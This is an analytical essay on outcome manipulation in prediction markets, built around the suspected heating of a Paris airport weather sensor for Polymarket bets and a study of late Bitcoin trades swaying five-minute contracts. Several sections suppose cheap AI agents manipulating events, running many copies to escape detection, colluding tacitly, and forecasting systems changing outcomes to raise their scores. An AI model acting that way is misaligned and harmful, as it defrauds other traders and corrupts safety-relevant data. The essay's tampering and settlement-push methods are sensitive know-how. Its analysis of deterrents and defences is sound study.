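# Cheap AI Agents and the Deterrents Against Outcome Manipulation

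## Changing an event to win a bet on it

Outcome manipulation is acting on an event, or on the measurement that decides it, to gain from the result. In match fixing, a familiar example, a gambler pays a player to lose and bets on the opponent. Prediction markets, where people trade contracts on questions such as who will win an election or how warm a city will get, let people bet on many events that few could bet on before. Most people who could profit by changing such an event don't try, because it takes effort, the payout is limited, they might get caught, and they have other things to lose. These deterrents may be weaker for AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that take a series of actions toward a goal with little supervision. A suspected case from Paris, with no known AI involvement, shows how these deterrents work.

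### The Paris sensor case

On 15 April 2026, the weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport recorded 18.8°C in the late afternoon, and then its readings began to fall. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the temperature reading jumped from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in twelve minutes that evening, while the humidity reading fell sharply. Polymarket, a blockchain-based prediction market, used that station to settle its daily bets on the highest temperature in Paris. A trader using the name xX25Xx had bet $119 that the high would not be 18°C. The trader made a profit of $21,398 on a stake about 20 times their usual bet, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026).

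The same sensor had recorded a similar spike nine days earlier, on 6 April, when its reading jumped to 22°C at about 7 p.m. after an afternoon average of 18°C. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Kim) reports winnings of $14,000 on 6 April and $20,000 on 15 April, which add up to the total of about $34,000 repeated in other reports. That total is rough. DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather* describes several winning accounts. One, less than a month old, won nearly $14,000 with a $735 stake on 6 April, and another turned $500 into more than $3,000 on 15 April. *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?* (Mealha, 2026) gives almost €30,000 for 6 April alone, which may be the two-day total in euros.

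Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police alleging tampering with an automated data processing system. It told DL News that it relied on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" as well as on the sensor data, but it has not said publicly what those findings were.

The hair dryer that made the headlines is a guess by enthusiasts on the forum of Infoclimat, a climate association whose members had flagged both spikes. Other people online suggested a lighter. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies weather data for insurers, told DL News that holding a portable heat source near the housing for a few minutes would be enough to raise the reading by several degrees, so the theory is plausible but unproven. The evidence for some kind of tampering is stronger, because no other station in the area recorded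 the jump. But nobody has shown publicly who did it, or that the winning traders heated the sensor themselves. One of them might have known what somebody else was planning.

On 19 April Polymarket switched its Paris contracts to a sensor at Le Bourget, another airport near the city. Mealha reports that it did not cancel the earlier contracts or refund the losers, although it had paused disputed bets on other occasions. The contracts still depended on a single airport station, so whoever worked out the trick at Charles de Gaulle could use the same method at Le Bourget.

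The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May, according to ANJ's *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a notice from the French gambling regulator. On 16 July the regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket as an unauthorised gambling site, and its notice cites the weather bets as an example of wagers that appeared rigged. 24matins' *Polymarket attaque son blocage en France et relance le bras de fer* (2026) reports that Polymarket said in August it had challenged the block in court. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of an arrest or charge over the sensor.

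### What the traders were buying

An event contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. If a contract costs 30 cents, traders as a group consider the event roughly 30% likely. Temperature markets offer several such contracts on the same day's high. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) describes those on Kalshi, Polymarket's main competitor, which range from "81°F or lower" through narrow bands to "90°F or higher". Together, their prices form a probability distribution for the next day's high.

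These prices are usually accurate. Crosier found that, across seven American cities, the Kalshi forecast after the first hour of trading had an error about 10% smaller than that of the best single public forecast. In Paris, if xX25Xx's $119 bought contracts that each paid $1, the price was about half a cent per contract, which fits the chance of under 1% reported in Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets*. A price that low suggests that the trader bought late, when the temperature had already peaked and 18°C looked certain to stand as the day's high. The price was correct as a forecast of the weather, so the Paris result should not be put down to a careless market.

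The contract, however, paid on the reading of one named instrument rather than on the weather in Paris itself. Settlement, the step that decides which side of a contract gets the money, relies on a named data source. Polymarket often takes its answers directly from official websites through a data feed called an oracle. Mealha notes that if the official figure is wrong, the market has no internal way to detect the error.

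The stake was so small because the market had little liquidity, meaning that a trader could not buy or sell much before the price moved far. Every contract bought at half a cent needs a seller willing to risk the other 99.5 cents. Staking $119,000 at that price, a thousand times the actual stake, would have required sellers prepared to lose more than $21 million. The contracts for 6 and 15 April together attracted about $1.4 million in bets, and that was already more than double the usual volume for Paris. A big order would have used up the cheap offers almost at once and pushed up the price.

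### Changing the event, moving the price, knowing in advance

Reporting on prediction markets tends to use "manipulation" for every kind of abuse. The word covers three separate things that need different defences.

If the allegation is right, Paris was outcome manipulation. Somebody altered the measurement that decided the contract, and so altered who got paid.

Price manipulation is trading to move a market's price without changing the event the market is about. If someone buys a temperature contract until it climbs from 5 cents to 30, the contract still pays nothing if the day stays cool. The manipulator has to profit some other way, for instance by selling to traders who follow the price up, or by misleading people who treat the price as news. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) simulates a rich and biased trader pushing the price of an election market while other traders partly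 follow the crowd. Other traders are the natural defence, because they can make money by correcting a wrong price. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) presents a model in which later trades undo part of the distortion, though some of it can last because traders also learn from the price they see. This defence doesn't work against someone who heats the temperature sensor, because the reading makes the manipulator's price correct and anyone who trades against it loses. Price manipulation and outcome manipulation are harder to distinguish when a contract settles on another market's price, as with the Bitcoin contracts that *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) examines.

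Insider trading exploits private knowledge of an event without changing the event. In April 2026 American prosecutors charged Gannon Van Dyke, an Army special forces soldier, over bets on the capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Van Dyke allegedly spent more than $33,000 on 13 bets, according to Axios' *U.S. soldier arrested for allegedly betting on Maduro raid* (2026). *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) reports a profit of $409,881 on trades made in the week before the raid. Van Dyke helped plan and carry out the operation, but the accusation concerns what the soldier knew, and nobody alleges that the United States carried out the raid to win a bet.

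Some people both have inside information about an event and can influence its outcome. NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026) reports that in April Kalshi banned and fined a handful of political candidates who had bet on themselves. A candidate knows things about the campaign that the public does not, and can also lose on purpose. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) described this problem long before the current boom, using the example of a congressional staffer who knows how a vote is likely to go and can also influence it.

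### Four deterrents, as they worked in Paris

A deterrent is anything that lowers the expected gain from manipulation. The four considered here are the cost of acting, limited winnings, the expected penalty, and restraint. All four were present in Paris, at very different strengths. What follows assumes that somebody did heat the sensor.

Tampering with the sensor took little effort. Engadget reports that it is on a public road, and Hallali estimates the work at a few minutes with a portable heater. But someone had to go there on two evenings, at an hour when the added heat would push the reading above the day's real high. That person could not have been at a sensor in another city on the same evening. The need to be physically present limits this kind of manipulation even when the equipment costs almost nothing.

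Limited winnings were a stronger deterrent. The reported $34,000 is a lot of money for two trips to an airport, but it is about 2% of the money bet on those two days, and there was no obvious way to win much more. Trying to win more would also have raised the risk of detection. Analysts noticed a bet of only $119 because it was 20 times the trader's normal size.

The expected penalty is the chance of being caught and punished, multiplied by the loss if that happens. In Paris, noticing the crime was much easier than finding the culprit. Infoclimat's members flagged the first spike the same evening. Hallali also spotted the anomalies, because the insurance policies that Hallali's firm certifies pay out on readings from that station. Tracing the money was harder. The regulator says that the versions of Polymarket open to French users had no system for verifying identity, and xX25Xx deleted the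 account once meteorologists had ruled out a natural cause. At least at first, investigators lacked linkage, the ability to show that many accounts or attempts belong to one actor. It is still unclear whether the winning accounts of 6 and 15 April had one owner or several. Polymarket traders can be caught, however. The company says that it identified a user trading on classified information and referred the matter to the Justice Department, and the charges against Van Dyke became public less than four months after the last of the bets.

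Restraint is whatever holds an actor back apart from cost and penalty, such as scruples, loyalty or, in an AI system, a trained refusal. There was a serious reason for it here, because pilots and controllers use the airport's readings for takeoffs, landings and the choice of runway, and Hallali told Insurance Journal that an error in them can be dangerous. Many people could have seen the opportunity. On Discord, where weather traders were discussing the case, one user called the hair dryer scam "a classic". It is impossible to know how many had thought of it earlier and decided against it, because the data don't record people who decline to cheat, and this makes restraint the hardest deterrent to measure and the easiest to forget when estimating what would happen without it.

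### The argument about AI agents

The thesis under test is that AI agents remove these obstacles. An agent costs so little to run that the expense of acting no longer matters. Many copies can run at once, so small winnings from many thin markets add up, and losing a few accounts to the authorities matters little. An agent may also have no goal beyond its task, in which case it would have no career, freedom or conscience to put at risk. If all of this holds, the deterrents fail together, and events that people have so far left alone become targets.

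Manipulators would have many markets to target. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Kalshi's climate and weather contracts alone were on pace for $1.1 billion of trading a year. Manipulating a settlement source also doesn't always require someone to visit it with a heater. According to Insurance Journal, an Israeli journalist said that Polymarket users had applied pressure to get a story about missile strikes changed. An AI agent can write to a journalist persistently, under many names and from anywhere.

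Each step of the thesis is open to challenge. Cheap labour adds no money to a thin market, so it doesn't raise the limit on winnings from any one contract. An agent normally acts for a person or firm, its principal, and a court can punish the principal regardless of what the agent cares about. Copies of one model may behave alike, which could make their actions easier to link. In a case like Paris, the agent would still need someone or something to hold the heat source. It would have to control a machine on the spot or recruit a person, who might refuse or later report the request.

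Few cases of AI agents changing an event to win a bet have been measured, so most of the evidence has to come from older kinds of deception by people and bots (automated accounts or programs, often simple scripts with no AI model). Click fraud, the faking of clicks on advertisements, is useful evidence because acting has cost almost nothing there for years. The trade in fake accounts shows the market price of looking like many people at once, which a manipulator must do to defeat linkage. In spoofing, a trader places orders intending to cancel them before anyone can accept. The trading is quick and cheap, so the contested deterrent is the expected penalty, which depends largely on whether the authorities can prove intent.

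All three distort signals more than they change events. A false click makes an advertisement look popular, and a spoofed order makes a share look in demand. The Paris case is similar, since the air over the city did not get any warmer on 15 April. When payment depends on a measurement, corrupting the measurement is enough. The comparison is weakest for contracts that settle on something many people can check, such as whether a president is still in office. Winning one of those by manipulation requires changing the fact, and automated click fraud is poor evidence of how hard that is.

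## When manipulation pays

The four deterrents in the Paris case fit into a single calculation. Suppose a trader buys n contracts at an average price of a dollars each, and then acts to raise the chance of the event to s. On average the contracts pay out ns dollars, and they cost na. Manipulation pays if

n(s − a) − c − qF − m > 0

where c is the cost of acting, q is the chance that the attempt leads to punishment, F is the loss if it does, and m is restraint, meaning the sum of money that would just overcome it. Limited winnings come in through n, which is small in a thin market, and through a, which rises with the size of the order.

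The gross gain, n(s − a), depends on the gap between the price and the chance of success, so a low price can make an unreliable method worthwhile. The Paris trader apparently bought about 21,500 contracts at roughly half a cent each. A method that worked one time in ten would have made an expected profit of about $2,000 on them. If the price was fair, buying them without tampering would have earned nothing on average.

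### Cost, penalty and restraint

For some people the cost of acting is close to zero because they control the event. Macey and Enriques (2026), in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, mention the chief executive of a large cryptocurrency exchange who read out all the words that people had bet on during an earnings call. A trader without such control can pay someone who has it. In *Prediction Markets are for Outcomes Beyond Our Control*, the pseudonymous blogger Lsusr gives the example of a market on whether Lsusr will publish a post the next day. Even if Lsusr has never heard of the market, a trader can buy contracts and offer Lsusr a small fee for the right result. For an outsider, then, c is at most the lowest fee that someone able to decide the event would accept. AI agents make the biggest difference where an outsider would otherwise need hours of work, and they are little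 help to a baseball pitcher who can already throw a bad pitch at no cost.

The penalty term comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. In the notation used here, the expected utility is

q × U(Y − F) + (1 − q) × U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offence, including any pleasure in it, and U converts money into utility. For someone who is risk neutral, which means valuing a gamble at its average result, this reduces to Y − qF. A risk-averse person dislikes a 2% chance of losing $10,000 more than a certain loss of $200, and is deterred more by a rise in F than by an equal percentage rise in q. For someone who enjoys risk it is the other way round. Later evidence on spoofing bears on which of the two matters more in practice.

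Becker also measures a prison term in money, as the offender's lost earnings plus the value of the lost freedom. With an AI agent, the penalty F depends on what the authorities can take from its principal. If they can't find the principal, F may be no more than the balance of one account.

In July 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates event contracts in the United States, settled a case against the former congressman George Santos. Macey and Enriques report that Santos had traded on whether he would attend the State of the Union address while posting misleading statements about his plans. He had to give up $17,569.98 and pay a $17,500 fine, and he may not trade for three years. The offence was price manipulation, but the same arithmetic applies to outcome manipulation. If the $17,569.98 was his profit, anyone facing the same terms would gain about $17,570 if undetected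 and lose about $17,500 if caught. Leaving aside the ban, legal fees and reputation, those terms deter only if the chance of getting caught is above about 50%.

Becker puts a person's "willingness to commit an illegal act" into a catch-all variable, alongside factors such as the income available from legal work. Expressing a person's unwillingness as a sum of money, m, makes it comparable with the other terms, but nobody can observe m directly. If a person would refuse at any price, m would be infinite and no market would be deep enough to make manipulation worthwhile.

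Evidence from stock markets suggests that the deterrents together are strong. Someone who bets against a company's shares and then burns down its factory could make far more than any weather market pays. Robin Hanson, an economist who helped to develop prediction markets, found very few cases of such sabotage. *Market Sabotage is Rare* describes a systems administrator who planted malicious code at the brokerage PaineWebber in 2002 after betting on a fall in its shares, lost money and got caught. In 2010 someone who had bet against a European company's stock poisoned its chief executive. The executive survived, and the poisoner also got caught. Hanson concludes that successful sabotage seems limited to people who trade with their own money, do the harm themselves and feel fairly safe from detection. This evidence doesn't show how much of the deterrence comes from penalties and how much from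 people's own restraint, and it would miss successful saboteurs whom nobody noticed. Hanson expects even less sabotage in prediction markets, which have less money at stake, except where the event is much easier to influence than a company's share price.

### A person and an agent in the same market

This example uses invented figures to show how much a lower cost of acting can matter. Sellers in a thin market offer 1,000 contracts at $0.30 each. A manipulator can raise the chance of the event to 80%, so the gross gain is 1,000 × (0.80 − 0.30), or $500. The chance of punishment is 2%, and punishment would cost the manipulator $10,000. The manipulator could be a person or an AI agent, and neither has any scruples. A person would spend $400 worth of time and travel on the attempt, while an agent would spend $5 on computing.

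| | Person | AI agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gross gain, n(s − a) | $500 | $500 |
| Cost of acting, c | −$400 | −$5 |
| Expected penalty, qF | −$200 | −$200 |
| Restraint, m | $0 | $0 |
| Expected result | −$100 | $295 |

The person doesn't act and the agent does, although the market, the law and the chance of detection are the same for both. The agent would act as long as doing so cost less than $300, so the cost doesn't have to fall to $5.

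A moderate change in any other term would make manipulation unprofitable for the agent again. The agent loses money if the chance of punishment rises from 2% to about 5%, if the loss rises from $10,000 to $25,000, if sellers offer only 400 contracts, or if it can raise the chance of the event only to 50%. So even when cheap labour removes one deterrent, manipulation can remain unprofitable in a very thin market or when the agent isn't very good at changing the event. The example favours the agent by assuming it is as capable as the person and no easier to catch.

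### Two hundred attempts at once

Suppose 200 copies of the agent each try this in a different market at the same time, and the authorities have an independent 2% chance of detecting each one. On average they will detect four. The chance that they detect at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%.

If investigators can't link the accounts, those four attempts cost $10,000 each and the other 196 go unpunished. The expected profit is 200 × $295, or $59,000. If a single detection exposes all 200 attempts and each receives the full penalty, the principal has a 98% chance of losing $2 million, against a gain of only $99,000 after running costs.

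On these figures, investigators could make the scheme unprofitable by linking far fewer than 200 accounts. Suppose they can only connect accounts in groups of three, so that detecting one attempt exposes two more. Each attempt then has a 5.9% chance of exposure (1 − 0.98³). That raises the expected penalty to about $590, more than the $495 that the agent would otherwise make, so the scheme loses money.

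The punishment has to grow with the number of linked attempts. If a court treated all 200 as one offence and imposed a single $10,000 fine, being linked would lower the expected penalty for the whole scheme from $40,000 to about $9,800. If the court also took back the winnings, which average $100,000, the scheme would lose about $9,000 on average.

Copies of one model might also make the same mistake, in which case the authorities would detect all of them or none. A 2% chance of losing everything leaves the expected profit at $59,000, but the principal now risks losing $2 million at once. Becker's distinction between attitudes to risk matters here, because a cautious principal would find a small chance of a very large loss harder to ignore. If the authorities detected each account independently, gains and losses would largely average out, and even a cautious principal could treat the penalties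 as a running cost.

Separate accounts can also hide who has gained. In *Guessing Games*, Sethi discusses an account that attracted attention by betting on an attack. More than 5.58 million contracts changed hands in the period Sethi examines, at prices of up to 55 cents. Sethi raises the possibility that the owner used a second wallet to bet against the attack while copycats were paying those prices, and made more there than the flagged account lost. That would be price manipulation, but someone manipulating outcomes could use the same trick so that the account under suspicion shows a loss.

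### Opposing manipulators

So far only one side has tried to change the event. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) studies a market inside a company, where employees bet on whether a project will finish on time and can also speed it up or delay it. Each trader starts with a different opinion, receives some private information, and chooses both a bet and an amount of manipulation. Manipulation shifts the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of success. Its cost rises at an increasing rate with the size of the shift and is the same in either direction.

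In equilibrium, traders who bet on success help the project and those who bet on failure hinder it. Part of this effort cancels out, so the company's employees spend time and money working against one another over a deadline. If two traders are equally risk-averse, their efforts cancel exactly only when the price is 50 cents.

When the price is below 50 cents, the optimist pushes harder than the pessimist. A given shift in log-odds changes a probability most when that probability is near one half. A shift of 0.5 takes a 50% chance to 62%, but a 10% chance only to about 15%. At prices below 50 cents, the optimist's estimate is closer to one half than the pessimist's, so the optimist expects more from the same effort. Above 50 cents, the pessimist pushes harder. The net effect always moves the probability toward 50%, though Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that with two traders it never pushes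 the probability past 50%.

This model includes no penalty or restraint, and the first small push costs almost nothing, so everyone with a bet manipulates at least a little. In Paris, somebody had to travel to the airport before they could move the temperature at all. A fixed cost like that deters most people with small bets. If AI agents removed it, more markets would resemble the model, though its assumption that traders on both sides can act would still fail in many of them.

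Macey and Enriques argue that a contract on who wins a baseball game is harder to corrupt than one on a single pitch, partly because a cheater can't know whether someone else is cheating for the other team. The possibility of an opposing cheater lowers s in the inequality.

### Manipulators who cooperate

Two people who can influence the same event may do better by pushing it the same way, and they may not need to agree on this in advance. Chakraborty and Das introduced a model of this in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* and developed it further two years later in *Trading On A Rigged Game* (2016). In the later paper, two players, Alice and Bob, can each trade once and then cast a vote of 0 or 1. The average vote decides what the contract pays. The vote stands for any action that helps decide an outcome, such as an engineer finishing a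 piece of software on time.

They trade with a market scoring rule, an automated system that lets each trader move the price and then pays according to whether the new price was more accurate than the old one. Under the quadratic version, a trader earns the reduction in the price's squared error. If a trader moves the price from 0.50 to 0.75 and the outcome is 1, the trader earns 0.50² − 0.25², or 0.1875. A trader who moves the price away from the outcome pays the increase in squared error.

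The price starts at 0.50 and Alice moves first. Suppose she raises it to some value x. She will now vote 1, since a higher outcome makes her trade more profitable, and Bob can work this out from the price. He has two good options:

- Vote 1 as well, which makes the outcome 1, and move the price to 1. He earns (1 − x)².
- Vote 0, which makes the outcome 0.5, and move the price back to 0.5. He earns (x − 0.5)².

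Bob earns more by voting with Alice as long as x is below 0.75. By symmetry, the threshold is 0.25 if Alice lowers the price. When Alice raises the price, she therefore stops at exactly 0.75, where Bob is indifferent and, in the equilibrium, votes with her. She earns 0.1875 and he earns 0.0625, a split of 75% to 25%. If she raised the price to 0.80, Bob would vote 0 and she would lose 0.09. Bob's private information about the question doesn't affect his trade or vote. Alice uses hers only to choose a direction, raising the price if she thinks Bob's honest vote would probably be 1 and lowering it if she thinks it would probably be 0. Their votes make the outcome exactly match the final price.

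This collusive equilibrium depends on Bob being likely enough to trade. If he stays out of the market, the model assumes that he votes honestly, and Alice has to guess his vote. When Bob is very likely to stay out, she sets the price equal to the outcome she expects, and the market becomes informative again. In one example with the quadratic rule, Alice believes there is a 75% chance that Bob's honest vote would be 1, and collusion ends only if the chance that he stays out is above about 95%. With the more common logarithmic rule, the threshold is 83% in one example and 96% in another.

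The result is worrying for enforcement because Alice and Bob never communicate. Bob follows because it is profitable, so investigators looking for messages or a shared bank account would find nothing. AI agents skilled enough at trading could arrive at the same behaviour without being told to collude. But the setting is unusual, because Alice and Bob control the whole outcome between them, acting costs nothing, and no one gets punished. The closest real case that Chakraborty and Das give is Augur, a prediction platform where people vote on how contracts settle and can also bet on them. Most voters in a large election have too little influence for the model to apply.

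### Paying forecasters so that none gains from harm

A company that wants a forecast could try to design the payments so that nobody profits from sabotage. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, call such a design principal-aligned, where the principal is whoever pays for the forecast and prefers some outcomes to others. *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) similarly describes principal-aligned scoring rules as rules that give forecasters an incentive to take beneficial actions.

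With one forecaster, a company can reward both honest reporting and a successful launch. Let r be the reported probability that a product will launch on time. Under the quadratic rule, the company pays the forecaster 2r − r² if the launch succeeds and charges the forecaster r² if it fails. The forecaster earns the most on average by reporting honestly, and earns more from success than from failure for any report above zero. If the company doesn't want to charge the forecaster for a failed launch, it can add a fixed fee to the payment.

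Manipulation can pay when several people forecast in turn and each earns only the improvement on the previous report. Someone who lowers the forecast from 0.9 to 0.3 gains 0.72 if the launch fails and loses 0.48 if it succeeds, so that person has a reason to delay the launch. Paying every forecaster the full score removes the problem but multiplies the total payment by the number of forecasters. Shi and colleagues prove that with n forecasters, any principal-aligned mechanism must in the worst case pay roughly n times as much as one that isn't.

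A public exchange can't remove the incentive to manipulate this way, because its traders pay one another. Every event contract has a holder who gains if the event happens and another who gains if it doesn't. Macey and Enriques want exchanges to refuse to list contracts whose outcomes a few people can easily decide. They compare this to Britain's Life Assurance Act of 1774, which banned insuring a stranger's life as a bet. The choice of scoring rule also matters for AI systems rewarded for accurate forecasts during training, because a system that can affect what it forecasts can improve its score either by forecasting better or by changing the outcome.

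### A ceiling on the winnings

An exchange that can't remove the incentive to manipulate can still limit it. The simplest case to calculate is Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule. An automated market maker using this rule always offers to trade and raises the price as people buy. In *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, Chen and Pennock include this market maker in a family whose losses can't exceed a fixed limit.

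Gnosis' *LMSR Primer*, a guide to software that uses the rule, gives the formula. For a contract with two outcomes, let y and z be the numbers of Yes and No contracts sold so far. The market maker keeps track of the quantity

C = b ln(e^(y/b) + e^(z/b))

and charges each buyer the amount by which the purchase increases C. The larger the parameter b, the more liquid the market.

If the price of Yes is p, buying n Yes contracts costs b ln(1 − p + p e^(n/b)). A manipulator who makes the event certain receives n dollars, so the profit is

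n − b ln(1 − p + p e^(n/b)) = b ln(1 / (p + (1 − p)e^(−n/b)))

As n grows, the term e^(−n/b) shrinks toward zero and the profit approaches b ln(1/p), which it can never exceed. With b = 100, the maximum profit is about $69 from a starting price of 50 cents, $120 from 30 cents and $461 from 1 cent.

Getting close to the ceiling is expensive. Starting from 30 cents with b = 100, a manipulator who buys until the price reaches 80 cents spends $125 and makes a profit of $98. Continuing to 99 cents costs another $300 and adds only $21 to the profit. Splitting the purchase among many accounts doesn't change the total cost, which depends only on the starting and finishing prices. Copies of an agent can win more by finding more markets, but they can't each win the full amount from the same one.

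The formula also shows how much liquidity an exchange would have to give up to deter cheap agents. In the earlier example, acting and the expected penalty together cost the person $600 and the agent $205. If either could make the event certain from a price of 30 cents, the exchange would have to keep b below about 500 to deter the person and below about 170 to deter the agent, a loss of about two thirds of the market's liquidity. Lsusr describes the same conflict more generally, writing that prediction markets work best when they are liquid but break once liquidity exceeds the price of influencing the outcome.

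The ceiling assumes that nobody trades against the manipulator. If others think the price has risen too far and sell until it falls back to 30 cents, the manipulator can buy again and win their money too. Polymarket uses an order book, in which traders post their own offers, so a manipulator there can win only as much as those traders are willing to risk. Measurements of real order books are therefore a better guide to the sums available than any choice of b.

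### Would other traders put a stop to it?

If manipulation became cheap, other traders would learn to expect it. Suppose a manipulator can force either outcome at the same cost. When Yes costs 10 cents, forcing Yes earns 90 cents a contract and forcing No earns only 10. As one reader commented on Lsusr's post, the market rewards people for bringing about whichever outcome is priced as least likely. Traders who understand this won't sell Yes for 10 cents. They will demand more until the price reaches 50 cents, where forcing either outcome earns the same amount.

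Manipulation can still be profitable at a price of 50 cents, although the maximum profit under the logarithmic rule falls from 2.3b at 10 cents to 0.69b. In the worked example, an agent that buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents and raises the chance of the event to 80% has an expected profit of $95 after costs and penalties, while the person would lose $300. The drift toward 50% therefore protects the market against manipulators with high costs but only reduces the profit of those with low costs. It also makes the forecast uninformative, because a price of 50 cents may be perfectly calibrated, in the sense that half of such events happen, without helping anyone predict which ones will.

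The same reader noticed that a manipulator can profit without causing the event. Suppose a contract pays $100 if Lsusr publishes a post, and Lsusr buys it for $1. Other traders guess the plan and bid the price up to $99. Lsusr can now sell for a profit of $98 without writing the post. Lsusr has then manipulated the price instead of the outcome, and the traders who were most confident that the post would appear lose their money.

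Often one outcome is easier to force than the other. A short burst of heat can raise the day's highest temperature in Paris, while lowering it would mean cooling the sensor throughout the warmest period. Traders who expected tampering there would have moved the price toward the outcome that is easier to produce, and the resulting price needn't be near 50%.

Traders also have to know how common manipulation is. Suppose the event in the example has a 30% chance when nobody interferes and an 80% chance when an agent does. If agents manipulate 2% of such markets, the fair price rises from 30 cents to 31, which only slightly reduces the agent's expected profit. With 1,000 contracts still for sale, that profit disappears only when the price reaches about 60 cents, which happens when agents manipulate 59% of the markets. A single manipulator might manipulate far fewer. In the model in *Settlement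 Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, the manipulator limits how often it tries because frequent attempts become less effective, and it still makes a profit. Many competing agents would have less reason to limit their attempts, because the resulting loss of profit would fall mostly on the other agents.

Traders who leave are a stronger check on manipulation than traders who adjust their prices. Macey and Enriques note that market makers lose money to better-informed traders and respond by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, and that some ordinary traders then stay away. Someone who secretly controls the event is especially dangerous to trade with. If nervous sellers cut their offers from 1,000 contracts to 500, the agent's profit disappears once agents manipulate 18% of the markets. If sellers offer fewer than 410, it doesn't pay to manipulate even the first market.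 But sellers can't refuse only the agent, so an honest trader who wants 1,000 contracts can't buy them either.

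## How much a market lets a manipulator win

When nervous sellers withdraw their offers, the market shrinks, which protects it by leaving a manipulator less to win. Extra liquidity does the opposite, and cheaper labour doesn't change either effect. In the earlier example, where sellers offer 1,000 contracts at 30 cents, even a guaranteed win brings in only $700 before labour costs.

Whether $700 is enough depends on what it costs to change the result. Heating the Paris sensor took the same effort however much money was bet on its reading. Other contracts settle on the price of a share, a metal or a cryptocurrency, which anyone with enough money can move by trading. The cost of moving it depends on how liquid the market for that asset is. The contracts most at risk are those that a manipulator can buy in quantity and that settle on something cheap to change. The best-measured case of this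 kind concerns Bitcoin, even though Bitcoin trades in such large amounts that it looks safe.

### A bet that lasts five minutes

Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract pays $1 if Bitcoin costs at least as much at the end of a five-minute window as it did at the start. Traders can bet on "Up" or "Down", and a new window opens every five minutes. Until August 2026 the contract settled on a single closing price from Chainlink, an oracle that combines Bitcoin prices from many exchanges. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, by David Dai, Ruizhe Jia and Shihao Yu, examines how people traded around the close.

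The suspected method is older than today's prediction markets. Kumar and Seppi (1992) analysed it for derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. A trader buys the derivative and then, just before settlement, trades the underlying asset to move its price in the direction that raises the derivative's value. The trader may lose money on the asset but still profits if the derivative gains more. On Polymarket, a trader who manipulates the price of Bitcoin also manipulates the outcome of a contract that depends on that price.

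In the median five-minute window, traders exchanged about 105,000 contracts on Polymarket and $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. The median price change over a window is only 6.6 basis points (hundredths of a percent), or $66 on a $100,000 coin, so a manipulator can decide a close finish with a small push in the last few seconds, without outweighing the whole window's Bitcoin trading. The manipulator can then resell the Bitcoin. Buying $1.7 million of it and reselling one basis point lower costs $170, before fees.

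The cost of manipulation rises quickly with the distance the price has to be pushed. Suppose each extra dollar of buying raises the price by the same amount, and the price falls back before the manipulator sells. Pushing the price twice as far then takes twice as much Bitcoin and doubles the average loss per coin, so it costs four times as much. If people are manipulating the contract, they are probably doing it mostly in windows that are nearly tied.

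### The last ten seconds

Dai, Jia and Yu used the contract's launch on 12 February 2026 as a natural experiment. They compared Binance trading from then until 8 April with trading between July and early October 2025, before Polymarket offered any contracts of this type. They divided every five-minute window into 30 ten-second intervals and compared the last interval with the first 25. A general rise in Bitcoin trading would affect all the intervals, so it couldn't produce a difference between them.

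The main measure is net order flow, the gap between aggressive buying and aggressive selling. A trader is aggressive when they accept somebody else's standing offer. After the launch, net order flow in the last ten seconds, relative to the rest of the window, was about 50% higher than before. Price movements in those seconds were 15% larger.

The jump in order flow was largest where a push was most likely to change the outcome. In about 6% of windows, the contract still cost between 40 and 60 cents with ten seconds left, and the extra order flow in these windows was about 3.9 times as large as in the others. Bitcoin's price also reversed about a quarter of its final move within the next ten seconds, compared with a tenth in the other windows. There was no such reversal before the launch. A push made only to win a bet should wear off, whereas news about Bitcoin should move the price permanently.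 Since most of the average move didn't reverse, some of the late trading probably reflected real information.

Professional traders behaved as if they had noticed. In the last ten seconds of near-even windows, the quantity on offer close to the current price rose by about 19% on Binance and fell by about 64% on Polymarket. It is fairly safe to sell Bitcoin on Binance to somebody who is buying it only to win a bet, because they know nothing special about its value. Selling them the Polymarket contract is dangerous, because they are about to move Bitcoin's price so that the contract pays out.

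### Overturning near-certain results

To identify likely pushes, the study ranks windows by the size of the net order flow in the last ten seconds, relative to the typical flow earlier in the same window. It counts the top tenth, 1,613 windows, as manipulated. This cut-off is a convention, and it would label a tenth of windows as manipulated even if nobody had manipulated any. But the ranking doesn't use the contract's price or result, so the labelling method can't by itself create a link between the label and either one.

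When Polymarket traders gave one side at least a 90% chance with ten seconds left, that side lost 1% of the time in normal windows. In manipulated windows where the late order flow went against it, it lost 34% of the time. At that rate, somebody who bought the underdog at 5 cents would get back almost $7 on average for every dollar staked. Manipulated windows were disproportionately common on weekends and overnight, when the same amount of money moves the Bitcoin price further. This comparison doesn't prove intent, because a burst of trading on real news could also push the price across the threshold that decided the bet.

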